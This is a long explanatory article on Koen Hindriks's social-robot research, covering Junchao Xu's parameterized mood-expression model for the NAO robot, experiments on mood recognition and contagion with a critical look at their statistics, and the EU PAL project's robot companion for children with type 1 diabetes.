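# Koen Hindriks's research on social robots: mood expression and robots for children

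## How a robot can show mood while it works, and whether people can read it

Koen Hindriks is Professor of Social Artificial Intelligence at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam and head of its Social AI Lab. Much of his work concerns social robots, which are built to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture and other social signals. He came to social robots from agent programming. TU Delft's *Koen V. Hindriks*, a profile from his years as an associate professor there, credits him with 3APL and GOAL, two languages for programming software agents that choose actions based on stored beliefs and goals. He was already a VU professor when he signed *Statement Rondetafelgesprek Drones en Killer Robots* on 14 January 2019, and he gave his inaugural lecture on 4 October that year. His spin-off company, Interactive Robotics, launched on 24 August 2016, according to Amsterdam Data Science's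 *Inaugural Lecture* (2019). VU Amsterdam's *prof. dr. Koen Hindriks* also lists him as director of Ex Machina, in Utrecht, since November 2018.

The experiments below used NAO, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall that can move its arms, head and legs but cannot change its facial expression. Interactive Robotics, founded three years after the experiments, adapts the same robot for classrooms, as Hindriks explained in Innovation Origins' *This is how science is going to make the robot more social* (2020). Junchao Xu, then a doctoral student at Delft, led the experiments. Mark Neerincx, Hindriks and Joost Broekens supervised the resulting thesis, *Affective Body Language of Humanoid Robots* (Xu, 2015), and co-authored its papers.

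The thesis relies on psychology's distinction between emotion and mood. Affect is the umbrella term for feelings, emotions and moods. An emotion is a short, intense response to an event and has its own behaviour, such as recoiling in fear, while a mood is lasting and diffuse and has no specific behaviour. Researchers often describe both by valence, which runs from negative to positive, and arousal, which runs from passive to active. Sadness and anger both have negative valence, but sadness is low in arousal and anger is high.

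### Why set gestures get in the way

Before Xu's work, humanoid robots usually expressed emotion with their bodies by copying recognisable human poses, such as raised hands for happiness, arms akimbo for anger, and hands over the eyes for fear. People can recognise these poses, but they are hard to use while a robot is doing something else. A robot that is carrying drinks or pointing out a direction cannot raise both hands to look happy. The poses also last only a few seconds, and the robot shows no affect between them. A robot with a mobile face could fill these gaps by smiling while it pointed, but NAO does not have one.

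Xu's method, the parameterized behaviour model, keeps the task movement and shows mood by changing how the robot performs it. A wave, for example, can be high, wide and quick, or low, narrow and slow. In the thesis, Xu calls waving a functional behaviour, meaning a movement the robot makes to do its task, and the height, width and speed are its parameters.

The idea had precedents, mostly in computer animation. One system, EMOTE, applied expressive changes to gestures that animators had already made. Catherine Pelachaud's group modified gestures before computing the movement of an on-screen character, Greta, and later transferred that model to NAO, where the robot's physical limits reduced its expressive range. Xu instead defined the parameters while building each behaviour for NAO, so that no permitted setting would make an arm hit the robot's body. Research on set expressions has also continued.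 Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Modulation of Emotional Expressions in Social Robots*, made emotional expressions stronger or weaker by changing how far the motion overshoots, whereas Xu's model adjusts the style in which the robot performs a task.

Xu calls the result mood rather than emotion because the expression can last as long as the robot keeps moving, does not trigger any action of its own, and is less intense than a dedicated pose. These are reasonable grounds for a design choice, but the 2013 experiments did not test whether viewers made the same distinction, and some participants described the robot in emotion words such as "angry" and "mad".

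### From a mood to a joint angle

The model has three layers. In the top layer, called the drive layer, a task scheduler selects the robot's next behaviour, and a separate affect generator holds the current mood as a number. The two work independently, so a change of mood never changes the order of the tasks. The middle layer holds the behaviour parameters, which control poses, such as how high the hand is, and motion, such as how fast the hand moves. The bottom layer turns these parameters into joint angles, first for the key poses and then, by interpolation, for the points between them.

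Formally, a behaviour is an ordered series of poses, and a pose is a set of joint values, j. The function of the behaviour imposes a condition on some of those joints:

B(j) = 0, or B(j) > 0, or B(j) < 0

For a wave, the condition is that the palm faces forward. The angle between the palm's direction and the robot's forward axis must be zero, which is an equation. For an arm gesture whose only requirement is to point upwards, the condition is a range of permitted shoulder angles, which is an inequality. Either way, more than one set of joint values usually satisfies it. That leftover freedom is the room for style, and a second formula uses it:

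j = M(p)

Here p is a style parameter and M is the rule that converts it into a joint value. Joints that the function does not need, such as the neck joints during a wave, can also be used for style.

The waving behaviour shows how this works in practice. The hand swings between an inward and an outward pose. Hand height, on a scale from 0 to 1, sets the pitch of the shoulder in degrees:

shoulder pitch = −130 × hand height + 57.14

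A hand height of 0.2 puts the upper arm at about 31 degrees, sloping down, and 0.9 puts it at about −60 degrees, well above the horizontal. Amplitude, also from 0 to 1, sets the width of the swing. When the hand is low, most of the swing comes from rotating the elbow by 50 × amplitude − 10 degrees to either side of a middle pose. This rotation stops increasing at 31 degrees, reached at an amplitude of 0.82, because a larger one could knock the arm against the body. Beyond that, the shoulder supplies the extra width. The software then searches for values of the remaining arm joints that keep the palm facing as nearly forward as possible. When the hand height passes 0.8, the robot switches to a second way of waving that uses a different pair of joints, since NAO's elbow cannot produce a wide, natural wave by bending alone.

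Speed is a fraction of the motor's maximum, set separately for the swing and for the arm's return to rest. Hold time is the pause at each end of the swing, from 0 to 5 seconds. The robot can repeat the swing 1 to 10 times. Finger straightness and the head's vertical and horizontal positions bring the total to nine parameters.

Pointing also has nine parameters, but some differ from those for waving. Amplitude is how far the arm stretches out, and palm direction replaces hand height. Hold time changes the most. In a wave, a pause at the end of each swing makes the movement jerky or sluggish, so a short hold suits a positive mood. In pointing, a long hold suits a positive mood because keeping the arm on the target looks willing and emphatic, while dropping it at once looks indifferent. A designer therefore cannot copy every setting from one behaviour to another.

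The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Xu's group built the rule into their first design. When participants then chose the settings, hold time for waving did not differ significantly between moods (p = 0.063). Hold time for pointing did differ, but it did not rise steadily from the unhappiest mood to the happiest. Some participants shortened the hold for an elated robot because repeated pointing already provided the emphasis.

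### What people chose when they set the parameters

The formulas don't specify which parameter values express which mood. Xu's group had worked out a mapping from research on human movement, but they also wanted to know whether ordinary users would arrive at the same one. In a study published in 2013, they asked 24 industrial design students to set all nine parameters for waving and for pointing at five levels of valence, from very unhappy through neutral to very happy. The students moved sliders on a screen and pressed a button to see the result on a real NAO. The parameters were reset to neutral before each new mood, and the order of behaviours and moods varied between students. A session took about 90 minutes.

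Every parameter changed with mood except the sideways position of the head in both behaviours, hold time in waving, and finger straightness in pointing, where a bent finger spoils the gesture. The average settings for waving show roughly how large the changes were.

| Waving parameter | Very unhappy | Neutral | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand height (0 to 1) | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Amplitude (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
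| Swing speed (share of maximum) | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Repetitions (1 to 10) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Finger straightness (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Head | lowered | about level | raised |

Afterwards each student compared their own version with the researchers' version, without knowing who had made which. For most moods, the students did not clearly favour either version. The clearest exception was neutral pointing, where 20 of the 24 preferred their own. The researchers had turned the palm upwards as a sign of openness, and several students thought this looked odd on a pointing arm.

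The students disagreed in ways the averages don't show. Their instructions specified valence but did not mention arousal. Most students made the unhappy robot slow, as if sad, but about a quarter made it point very fast because they pictured it as annoyed or aggressive. When Xu's group sorted the settings into clusters, they also found that the mood a parameter conveyed could depend on the other parameters. A small wave expressed sadness or depression when it was slow, but excitement when it was fast and the hand was held high, because the short swing made the movement look even quicker.

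The group then analysed the same 24 sets of data in two ways to find which parameters mattered most. They first used a regression, which measures how well the parameter settings predict the intended mood. For waving, the vertical position of the head alone accounted for 84% of the variation. Hand height added 4 percentage points and speed 2, while repetition and amplitude added less than half a point each. These increments exaggerate the gap because the parameters tended to rise together, and the regression attributes any shared effect to whichever parameter is entered first. The group also analysed the students' own rankings, which placed hand height first for waving, speed second and the head a close third. Agreement among the students was modest, at 0.35 for waving and 0.17 for pointing on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

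Using both analyses, Xu's group settled on five important parameters for waving (hand height, speed, vertical head position, amplitude and repetition) and three for pointing (vertical head position, amplitude and speed). Since vertical head position, amplitude and speed are on both lists, they are reasonable parameters to try first in a new behaviour, but two arm gestures are too few to show that they would matter in every behaviour.

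### Whether other people could tell the moods apart

The students knew what mood they were trying to produce. In a second experiment, Xu, Broekens and colleagues (2013), in *Bodily mood expression*, tested whether 26 new participants, 13 women and 13 men, could see it in the finished movements. The researchers started from the students' average settings and adjusted the movements by hand where averaging had made them unnatural. They also added a sixth, angry version, because averaging had obscured the settings of the minority who had designed anger.

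In a paired comparison, two NAO robots performed the same behaviour at the same time in different moods, and the participant judged which had the higher valence and which the higher arousal. A statistical method developed by Thurstone converts many such choices into positions on a scale. The more participants agree on which of two movements ranks higher, the farther apart the method places them. Neither this experiment nor the design study needed a Wizard of Oz set-up, in which a hidden person does part of what the robot appears to do by itself, because the robots only had to play prepared movements.

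With all parameters in use and the neutral wave at zero, the valence values of the five original waves were in the intended order: −1.54, −0.68, 0, 0.71 and 1.44. Participants could tell every pair of waves apart by valence. For pointing, they could tell apart every pair except unhappy and neutral. Xu and colleagues counted at least four distinguishable levels of arousal rather than five, because participants could not tell unhappy from very unhappy in either behaviour.

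Anger was the hardest mood to convey. Participants rated the angry wave at −0.07 for valence, no different from neutral, and rated angry pointing as positive, at 0.48. The researchers think a large, fast, repeated pointing movement looks like excitement.

Participants could have put the same five waves in the correct order of valence by judging energy alone, because the waves' arousal scores (−1.26, −0.66, 0, 0.64 and 1.42) nearly matched their valence scores. Only the angry version combined high energy with a negative mood, and participants misread its valence. Xu acknowledges that most of the parameters raise valence and arousal together, so the model handles cheerful, lively moods and sad, slow ones far better than angry or calmly content ones. The angry wave partly succeeded when the researchers changed only the important parameters. Participants then saw it as negative, at −0.60, perhaps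 because a longer hold made it jerkier.

That version of the movements came from a further test, in which each participant saw the moods expressed by changing all nine parameters, only the important ones, or only the unimportant ones. Changing only the unimportant parameters worked significantly worse than either alternative, although people could still recognize an unhappy wave. Valence did not differ significantly between changing all the parameters and changing only the important ones (p = 0.205 for waving and p = 0.671 for pointing). Xu concluded that changing only the important parameters works almost as well as changing all nine.

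The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a simpler robot, but it does not establish that the two versions are equal. A high p-value means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a real difference that 26 people are too few to reveal. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to set the largest acceptable loss beforehand and then show that the data ruled out anything larger. The results may also show a loss, since participants could tell happy from very happy pointing when all the parameters changed, but not when only the important three did. This is probably because repetition was not among the parameters judged important for pointing. The same caution applies to the finding that men and women, and Chinese and non-Chinese participants, gave similar answers, since each group had only 13 members.

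A larger reservation is that comparing two movements is easier than naming a mood from one. The researchers chose comparison because people are poor at assigning numbers to a single impression and much better at saying which of two things has more of some quality. Someone who sees a robot give one slow, low wave can't tell whether it is sad or just slow without knowing how it normally waves. A livelier robot beside it gives the viewer something to compare it with. The viewer also knows from the question what to look for, and a pure guess is right half the time. The scores show only that the happy wave looked more positive than the others, not that anyone would have called it happy.

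The experiment shows that people can see changes in the style of a gesture a robot makes as part of its task, and that they rank those changes consistently. Outside the laboratory, people have no second robot for comparison and are usually paying attention to what the robot is doing. Xu and colleagues left open whether anyone would notice the mood under those conditions, and the group later tried the model in an imitation game, a lecture and a storytelling session.

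## Experiments on how a robot's mood affects people

In the recognition experiment, people only had to compare two robots. In Xu's next three experiments, they played a game, followed a lecture or listened to a story. Xu's group wanted to know whether people occupied with these tasks would still notice the mood NAO was set to express, and whether their own mood would move towards it. Psychologists call the second effect mood contagion. One explanation for it between people is that observers unintentionally copy an expression, such as a smile or a slump, and copying it changes how they feel.

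### The imitation game

Xu's group took the game from work on a robot companion for children with diabetes, but the players in this experiment were 36 Delft students aged 19 to 41. NAO stood on a desk and made a sequence of arm movements, pointing up or down with one arm or both, and the player repeated the sequence in mirror image. The robot named each gesture as it made it ("Left up"), then said whether the player had got the sequence right. Its voice and wording stayed neutral. The players believed that the robot could see them, but an operator in the next room watched them by webcam and entered their gestures into the system, an arrangement known as a Wizard of Oz set-up.

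Each player completed two sessions of ten sequences. In one session the robot showed a positive mood with large, fast gestures and a raised head, and in the other it showed a negative mood with small, slow gestures and a lowered head. Half the players had the positive session first. The group also assigned half the players to an easy version of the game and half to a hard one, and their average scores were 72% and 33%. Nobody mentioned mood beforehand, and a prize for the best score gave players a reason to concentrate on the sequences. After both sessions, the players rated the robot's mood and their own on nine-point picture scales for valence and arousal.

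Players could tell the two moods apart in both versions of the game. They rated the positive robot as positive and active, and the negative robot as passive. However, they did not rate the negative robot's valence significantly below neutral (p = 0.666), so the experiment in effect compared a cheerful, lively robot with a subdued one.

The group had also predicted that players would score better with the negative robot. Earlier psychological research had linked neutral and negative moods to close attention to detail, and positive moods to looser, more creative thinking. Copying an exact sequence needs attention to detail, so players who caught the robot's mood should score lower when it was cheerful. Lower scores would be evidence of contagion that did not depend on players' own reports of their mood.

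| | Easy game | Hard game |
|---|---|---|
| Players' own mood followed the robot's | Yes, in valence and arousal | No significant effect |
| Players scored better with the negative robot | No significant effect | Yes |

Both predicted effects appeared, but in different players: reported mood changed only in the easy game, and scores only in the hard game. Xu's group suggested that the hard game left too little attention for mood contagion, or had already lowered players' moods as far as a laboratory game could. They suggested that scores did not change in the easy game because players were close to perfect whatever their mood. This explanation for the easy game is not convincing, because an average score of 72% leaves a good deal of room for improvement.

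The group also did not adjust its follow-up tests for the number of comparisons, which raises the chance of a false positive. It compared the two robot moods on valence, arousal and score in each of two versions of the game, making six comparisons. The changes in mood in the easy game would remain significant after a correction for all six, but the difference in scores in the hard game, with a p-value of about 0.02, would not. A significant result in one version and a non-significant result in the other also do not establish that the versions differ, because the group tested each version separately and did not report a direct test of the difference.

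Even if the difference in scores is real, mood may not have caused it. Slow gestures make a sequence last longer, so players have to remember it for longer, but they may also make each gesture easier to take in. One player found the cheerful robot's head movements distracting. Xu concedes in the thesis that some other aspect of the robot's movement may have changed the scores. To separate the effects of mood and movement, the group proposed a follow-up in which a robot would first influence people's mood and they would then do a separate task.

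The self-reports also have problems. Players rated their mood only after both sessions, so they had to recall how the first one had felt, and the arousal they reported for it had faded. They also rated the robot and themselves together, so someone who had enjoyed one session more may have marked both higher. Players were told to copy only the direction of each gesture, but the videos showed some of them copying its style too, and making large, quick movements may lift a person's mood no matter who demonstrates them. The group believed that copying strengthened the contagion without being its main cause, but they could not test this in the experiment. A pilot analysis of players' faces and bodies on video did not help, because the clearest expression was a smile and players mostly smiled when they made mistakes.

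Players' comments at least confirm that many of them consciously noticed a mood, though they often attributed it to things that had not changed. Some heard it in the robot's voice, and one thought their own mistakes had put the robot in a bad mood.

### The robot lecturer

Students do not copy a lecturer's gestures, so a lecture avoids the problem of imitation. In *Effects of bodily mood expression of a robotic teacher on students*, Xu, Broekens and colleagues (2014) had NAO teach part of a master's course on artificial intelligence at Delft. The robot spoke for about half an hour on material that would be in the exam, with slides, a short break and quiz questions that students answered on handheld clickers. Eighteen students attended a lecture with positive gestures and 16 attended one with negative gestures. Both lectures used the same script, slides and gestures, but the researchers varied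 the style of 41 gestures using 12 parameters.

Students rated their own mood at the start, in the break and at the end. By the break, arousal had risen more in the positive group (p = 0.012). A randomly chosen student from that group had about a 74% chance of showing a larger rise than a randomly chosen student from the other group, counting ties as half. By the end the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.064). Self-reported valence did not differ significantly at either point. The students had become more alert, but the researchers' definition of a positive mood also included positive valence. Large, fast gestures might wake up an audience without conveying any mood.

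The evidence on valence comes from two observers who watched video recordings and gave the whole audience a valence score and an arousal score for each of 29 minutes. Both scores were higher for the positive lecture (p < 0.001). The observers also noted more laughter during that lecture, and only its audience applauded at the end.

These p-values make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The test treated the 29 minutes as independent observations, but they all came from the same people in the same room, and an audience that is cheerful in one minute is likely to be cheerful in the next. The minute-by-minute scores are good evidence that the two audiences behaved differently, but they cannot show that the gestures were the reason, because the robot gave only one lecture in each mood. A couple of students who laughed easily, or a different time of day, could have produced the same pattern.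 Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but it does not stop students from influencing one another once they sit together. The same problem affects the individual questionnaires, though less severely. Separating the effect of the gestures from that of the audience would take several lectures in each mood.

Students in the positive group also gave the lecture a significantly higher total across six ratings, including enthusiasm, friendliness and overall satisfaction (p = 0.034), although no single rating was significantly higher. After the researchers excluded one outlying student, the total for gesture quality was also higher, but not significantly (p = 0.064).

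Inverse reported the result more confidently. *Empathy for Humanoid Robots Is Ideal UI for Elementary Schools* quoted an unnamed researcher as saying "This was a large effect" and that the positive group had applauded and all wanted selfies with the robot. The difference in lecture ratings is about 0.76 standard deviations, which many researchers would call fairly large. But with 34 students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to about 1.5, so the true effect could be very large or close to zero. People also applaud and take selfies as a group, so each audience amounts to one observation of these behaviors.

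Quiz scores did not differ, with a median of four correct answers out of six in both groups. Xu suggests that the questions depended mainly on the content, that students spent almost 40% of their attention on the slides, and that any benefit to learning might take longer to appear. Later research gives little reason to expect a large benefit from a robot in this role. *Social robots* (de Winter, Dodou and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis that Broekens co-authored, found a strong benefit when a robot assisted a human teacher (d = 0.88) and none when it replaced one (d = −0.06). However, the meta-analysis compared robots with human teachers, whereas this experiment compared two styles of robot. It also excluded quizzes in which the robot asked the questions, as NAO did here.

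The contagion claim is also harder to interpret because students' ratings of the robot's mood did not differ significantly between the two groups, either in the break or at the end. Xu suggests that the contagion may have happened subconsciously, as it can between people, or that students took the livelier gestures as a sign of good teaching instead of a good mood. Both are possible, but with groups this small, students may also have noticed the difference in mood without their ratings differing significantly. The thesis later treats the change in students' moods as indirect evidence that they had perceived the robot's mood. That argument assumes that the perceived mood caused the change, which is what the experiment was meant to test.

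### The storyteller

In the third experiment, published in 2015, the group reused the lecture gestures with stories whose words had their own mood. NAO told two short inspirational stories, one about an ice cream and one about a cracked pot, to 66 adults aged 19 to 48. Five people had rated how positive or negative each sentence was, and the group used their ratings to set the gestures. One group of listeners saw gestures that matched the mood of each sentence, and a second saw gestures with the opposite mood. For a third, the robot made no arm gestures and only shifted its legs at random. All listeners heard the same voice.

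Listeners said the matching gestures fit the story better than the opposite ones. Since the mood of the stories kept changing, Xu took this as evidence that the model can express a mood that develops over time. Listeners also judged the matching gestures more helpful for understanding the story's mood and more effective at strengthening it. For these two ratings, the useful comparison is with the opposite gestures, because people who saw no arm gestures had little basis for calling them helpful.

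A second measure did not support participants' belief that matching gestures had made the mood stronger. While listening, they used an on-screen button to mark the story's mood whenever they thought it had changed, and their marks did not differ significantly between the three groups. Xu points out that it is hard to watch a robot and use a button at the same time, and that the mood of the stories changed too often to be measured cleanly. A story whose mood changed only once would be a better test.

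The main prediction about contagion failed. The researchers had expected listeners' own moods to change most when words and gestures agreed. In the cracked pot story, valence changed differently in the three groups, but not in the predicted pattern. In the ice cream story, arousal rose more with the opposite gestures than with the matching ones (p = 0.023). Xu concludes that the gestures influenced how listeners' moods developed, which is a much weaker claim than contagion, because contagion requires people's moods to move towards the robot's.

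The robot's speech may have limited the effect of its gestures. Listeners estimated that they gave 52% of their attention to the speech, 26% to the robot's movements and 22% to the laptop they used to mark the mood. The robot seemed more enthusiastic with either kind of gesture than with none, but the three groups did not differ significantly in how immersed they felt or in their overall satisfaction.

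### Later studies of mood contagion from robots

Later authors have sometimes described these results as firmer than they are. *Embarrassment in HRI*, a paper on human-robot interaction, calls mood contagion through a robot's pose and motion "proved". In *Co-Creating with a Robot Facilitator*, de Rooij, van den Broek and colleagues (2024) cite the lecture and storytelling experiments as evidence that a positive robot raises people's valence. But in the lecture, only the observers' scores for the whole audience showed this, and the storytelling experiment did not find the predicted effect.

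In their own follow-up experiment, NAO led 110 students, in 29 small groups, through five tasks about student health in a positive, neutral or negative style. The team designed the gestures using the Delft principles, but also varied the robot's voice and eye lights. Students with the positive robot reported an average valence of 3.92 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.79 in each of the other two conditions.

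The case for contagion depends on splitting that small difference into an indirect effect, through how students perceived the robot's mood, and a direct effect. Students rated the positive robot's mood 0.67 points higher than the negative robot's, and their own mood was 0.49 points higher for each additional point they gave the robot's mood. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.32 points, which was significant. The direct effect was −0.21 points and not significant, so the total benefit was only about 0.11 points.

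The second step is the least certain, because the researchers assigned the robot's style at random but could not assign how positive each student thought the robot was. A student who was already enjoying the session may have judged the robot more kindly, which would produce the same correlation without any contagion. Students also reported paying more attention to what the robot said than to its body language, so any effect may come more from the voice than from the gestures.

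A study of fear provides stronger evidence that a robot's movements can affect people's bodies. University of Amsterdam's *Breathing robots reveal how fear spreads through touch* (2025) describes an experiment led by the psychologist Zachary Witkower, in which students hugged a furry robot while they watched a frightening film clip. The robot's motorised ribs stayed still, moved at a calm breathing pace or moved rapidly. Heart rate rose most in the students whose robot "breathed" rapidly, and they also judged that robot to be afraid. According to PsyPost's *Scientists show humans can catch fear from a breathing robot*, the participants were 103 undergraduates, most of them women. Measuring heart rate is an advantage over the Delft experiments, because people can slant their questionnaire answers towards what is expected more easily than their heart rate. However, the study tested a short-lived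 emotion, conveyed by touch, in people already frightened by a film. It makes contagion from robots more plausible in general, but does not confirm that a mood can spread through the style of a gesture.

Other recent work leaves the question open. In *Exploring LLM-powered multi-session human-robot interactions with university students* (2025), students talked with a robot in four sessions and reported no significant change in mood on the same type of picture scale. The researchers did not vary the robot's mood, so the study did not test contagion, but it gives no sign that a robot's company alone improves people's mood. *Humanoid Musical Robots as Experimental Interfaces for Music-Evoked Emotion* (2026) proposes a more direct test. People would watch a humanoid robot repeat the same piece of music with different visual cues, and after each performance they would rate both the emotion they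 saw and the emotion they felt. This would avoid the delay that weakened the imitation game, and since people would only watch, there would be no memory task for the robot's movements to disrupt.

None of the three Delft experiments included children, although the imitation game had been designed for them. Robots showed emotion through gesture and posture in 82 (78%) of the studies covered by *Affective Computing Approaches in Child–Robot Interaction*, a 2026 review. Inverse reported that the Delft researchers were also working with primary schools on short robot lectures about diabetes, and presumed that a positive robot would hold children's interest better. The experiment with students at a university lecture is a poor guide to that, because children may respond more strongly to a lively robot or find it more distracting.

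## The PAL project: a robot companion for children with diabetes

PAL, short for Personal Assistant for a healthy Lifestyle, was a four-year European project to build a robot companion for children with type 1 diabetes to use in everyday life. In type 1 diabetes the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so the patient has to take it as medicine. In *Socio-Cognitive Engineering of a Robotic Partner for Child's Diabetes Self-Management*, Neerincx, van Vught and colleagues (2019) list the daily tasks: measuring blood glucose at least four times, counting the carbohydrates in every meal and snack, planning for exercise, and working out and taking the right dose of insulin. Low blood glucose, or a "hypo", starts with trembling and sweating and can lead to confusion or a seizure. High blood glucose causes thirst, headaches and tiredness, and over the years the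 disease can damage the eyes, nerves and kidneys.

Parents can manage most of this for a young child, but the child then gets little practice. At puberty, hormones make glucose harder to control just as many children start to resist their parents' advice, and control of the disease tends to get worse. PAL therefore targeted children aged 7 to 14. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the goal was for children and their carers to share responsibility adequately before adolescence.

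The project ran from March 2015 to February 2019 with funding from the EU's Horizon 2020 programme. TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, coordinated 11 partners, including TU Delft, Imperial College London, the German AI centre DFKI, hospitals in the Netherlands and Italy, and a patient association in each country. TNO's *Protocol PAL-643783-2* (2016) presents PAL as the successor to ALIZ-E, an earlier European project on how a social robot could support children with diabetes. In an ALIZ-E study, *Integrating Robot Support Functions into Varied Activities at Returning Hospital Visits* (2016), Looije, Neerincx and colleagues studied three one-hour sessions about two weeks apart and found positive effects on engagement and bonding. In a separate trial with 27 children, *Design and evaluation of a personal robot playing a self-management education game* (2017), diabetes knowledge rose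 in children who played a quiz with a robot but not in those who received only usual care. Neither study lasted long enough to show whether a robot could hold a child's interest for months.

### From the hospital to the tablet

Suppose a nine-year-old girl wants to sleep over at a friend's house. At the hospital, she and a parent sit down with a health professional, who opens a screen called PAL Control and selects the sleepover as an "achievement". The achievement is divided into learning goals, such as knowing when to measure her glucose and what to do if she starts to tremble, and each goal is divided into tasks, such as quiz questions or a round of a memory game. She then meets the robot NAO. They introduce themselves and either quiz each other with multiple-choice questions or play a fast game of sorting foods into categories.

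At home she opens the MyPAL app on a tablet, where an animated double of the robot greets her. She can play the games, watch short videos about diabetes, chat with the double, and keep a diary of her meals, glucose, insulin, activities and feelings. She earns coins by completing tasks and can spend them on backgrounds, colours for the double and dance moves. About three months later she goes back to the hospital, where NAO performs the dance she put together on the tablet. The health professional can follow her progress on PAL Control, and her parents on a simpler screen called PAL Inform.

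The robot and its double can act as one character because they share an online knowledge base. The knowledge base is built around an ontology, a formal description of concepts and how they relate. For example, an insulin pen and an insulin pump are both devices, and a certain quiz task counts towards a certain goal. One part of the ontology stores the who, what, when, where, why and how of each past event, along with a trigger, such as the child logging in, that can prompt the robot or the double to mention the event later. A single model of movement and expression controls both bodies.

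Neerincx and colleagues summarise a study at a diabetes camp in which children bonded more strongly with the physical robot than with its double. The difference was smaller among children who saw the two as the same character, so the team made them more alike. This was a sensible step, although the study does not show that similarity causes bonding. Children who already liked the double may have been more willing to accept it as the robot.

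The team called its design method socio-cognitive engineering. Designers first collect what they know about the users, the relevant psychology and the available technology. They then write down what the system should do, in which situation, and what effect they expect, which they call a claim. They test the claims on a prototype before revising it. For example, one requirement was that PAL should give health professionals an overview of each child's goals, and the matching claim was that the professionals would spot progress and delays quickly. PAL went through this cycle three times. Children contributed through photographs, drawings, stories and role play, and the team chose or built 19 measuring instruments to test the claims.

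The tests exposed problems the designers had not foreseen. *Usability of the PAL objectives dashboard for children's diabetes self-management education* reports a test with twelve children, in which colours and layers helped somewhat to explain the goals screen, but icons did not explain enough. Health professionals later assigned more tasks than the children could finish, because they wanted to offer a choice and make sure nobody ran out of tasks.

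### What the robot could tell parents

By default, a child could share information with PAL, but PAL could not pass it on to parents or health professionals. The exception was that PAL had to report signs of serious risk to both, such as very high or low glucose or a long-lasting negative mood. Families could change the default by making agreements. An agreement permits, forbids or requires sharing certain information with a certain person under a certain condition, such as while the child is staying with a friend. In the final trial, the child, a parent and the health professional made these agreements together at the hospital. This is better than adults deciding alone, but a nine-year-old may find it hard to refuse a parent and a health professional in person.

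In *Design, ontology and evaluation of PAL prototype supporting shared child-caregiver responsibility*, Blanson Henkemans, Oleari and colleagues (2019) describe sessions at an Italian summer camp where the team asked 39 children and 45 parents what they wanted. All the parents wanted to see glucose values and carbohydrates, and 83% wanted to see insulin doses. The children agreed to share these and details of their sports, but were less keen to report what they ate away from home. They were willing to show their feelings only in outline, such as with an emoticon, and wanted to keep what they wrote in the diary private. In keeping with this, the parents' screen showed learning progress and a summary of the diary data, but no pictures or diary text.

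PAL also had software that classified children's messages as positive, neutral or negative, partly to alert a carer if a child seemed unhappy for a long time. It was fairly accurate in Dutch but failed in Italian. In the first phase of the final trial it classified 389 of 417 Italian messages as positive, compared with 43 of 461 Dutch ones. It counted "OK", names and random keystrokes as positive, and a friendly greeting to the robot as negative. The developers had trained the Italian version on text that did not reflect children's vocabulary, and the team judged that version unusable.

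### Hindriks's part, and robots that explain themselves

TU Delft's *A robot friend for ill children*, a profile from December 2016, overstates Hindriks's role in PAL by crediting him with developing the robot. The profile is mainly about his hospital robot for children with cancer. Neerincx led PAL's main methods paper, whose 11 authors include Broekens but not Hindriks. Hindriks is not an author of the final evaluation report either, and CORDIS lists him on only one of the project's publications, a 2016 paper with Frank Kaptein, Broekens and Neerincx. That paper describes a way to compute a software agent's emotions from its beliefs and desires, which builds on his earlier work on agent programming.

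Hindriks also wrote a 2017 paper with Rosemarijn Looije and Neerincx on specifying and testing the design of robots that help children change their behaviour. He co-supervised Looije's dissertation, *The situated Design Rationale* (2019), and, with Neerincx and Broekens, Kaptein's dissertation on robots that explain their own actions.

Such a robot might tell a child that blood glucose below 4.0 millimoles per litre means a hypo. If the child asks why it said so, it can give a goal ("I want to teach you to recognise a hypo") or a belief ("I think you don't know which values mean a hypo"). In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017) compared these two kinds of explanation in a study of 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents at a diabetes camp. They arranged the robot's reasoning as a tree, with its main goal at the top and its actions at the bottom.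 The goal explanation gave the goal directly above an action, and the belief explanation gave the belief that had triggered the action. NAO described a series of actions and gave both explanations for each. Participants chose the one that best helped them understand.

Adults were significantly more likely than children to choose goals. Kaptein and colleagues had predicted this, partly because adults more strongly want to know the purpose of what they are being taught. Children may still have preferred goals to beliefs, but less strongly than adults did. The groups also differed in role as well as age. The children were patients whom the robot was designed to teach, while the adults were parents judging how it taught their children, and this alone might make them care more about the robot's purpose.

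A preference for one explanation also does not show that explanations help. In *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, Kaptein (2020) reports a longer test in which 48 children aged 6 to 14 used the app for two and a half to three months. They alternated between explanations that gave a goal, explanations that expressed the goal in emotional terms ("I would be happy for you if..."), and no explanation. Children followed the double's activity suggestions more often when it did not explain them, the opposite of what Kaptein expected. The type of explanation made no difference to how long they played the quiz, how many tips they requested or how often they asked for an explanation.

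Kaptein left the cause open, but two features of the design may explain the result. An activity often served many goals, and the software chose one at random, so a child could receive a reason that was true but uninteresting. The explanation also shared a speech bubble with the suggestion, so children had more text to read before playing. These explanations did not motivate children in the test, but a better-chosen reason might. TU Delft's *PAL 4 Future Health* reports that one speaker at PAL's closing event saw little need for explanations when a system worked but wanted them when it didn't.

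### What the field tests measured

The team tested three versions of PAL with children in the Netherlands and Italy, at home and in hospital.

| Version | Children | Length of use | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL 1.0 (2016) | 21, aged 7 to 10 | 1 month | None |
| PAL 2.0 (2017) | 35, aged 7 to 12 | 3 to 4 months | None reported |
| PAL 3.0 (2018) | 49, aged 7 to 14 | 3 months | 25 of the 49, on a waiting list |

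The first test involved fewer children than the 30 to 45 TNO had planned for. Children enjoyed the robot and knew more about diabetes afterwards, but there was no comparison group to show how much they would have learned anyway. The system was also unreliable and hard to use, which put off health professionals.

In the second test, most children stopped using the app within weeks. Many had taken part in the first test and found too little that was new. The test also ran through the summer holidays, and parents complained of technical problems. Blanson Henkemans and colleagues found no effect on quality of life and no clear sign that children kept up their diaries. The children who took part did say that they liked the robot and its double and saw them as a buddy.

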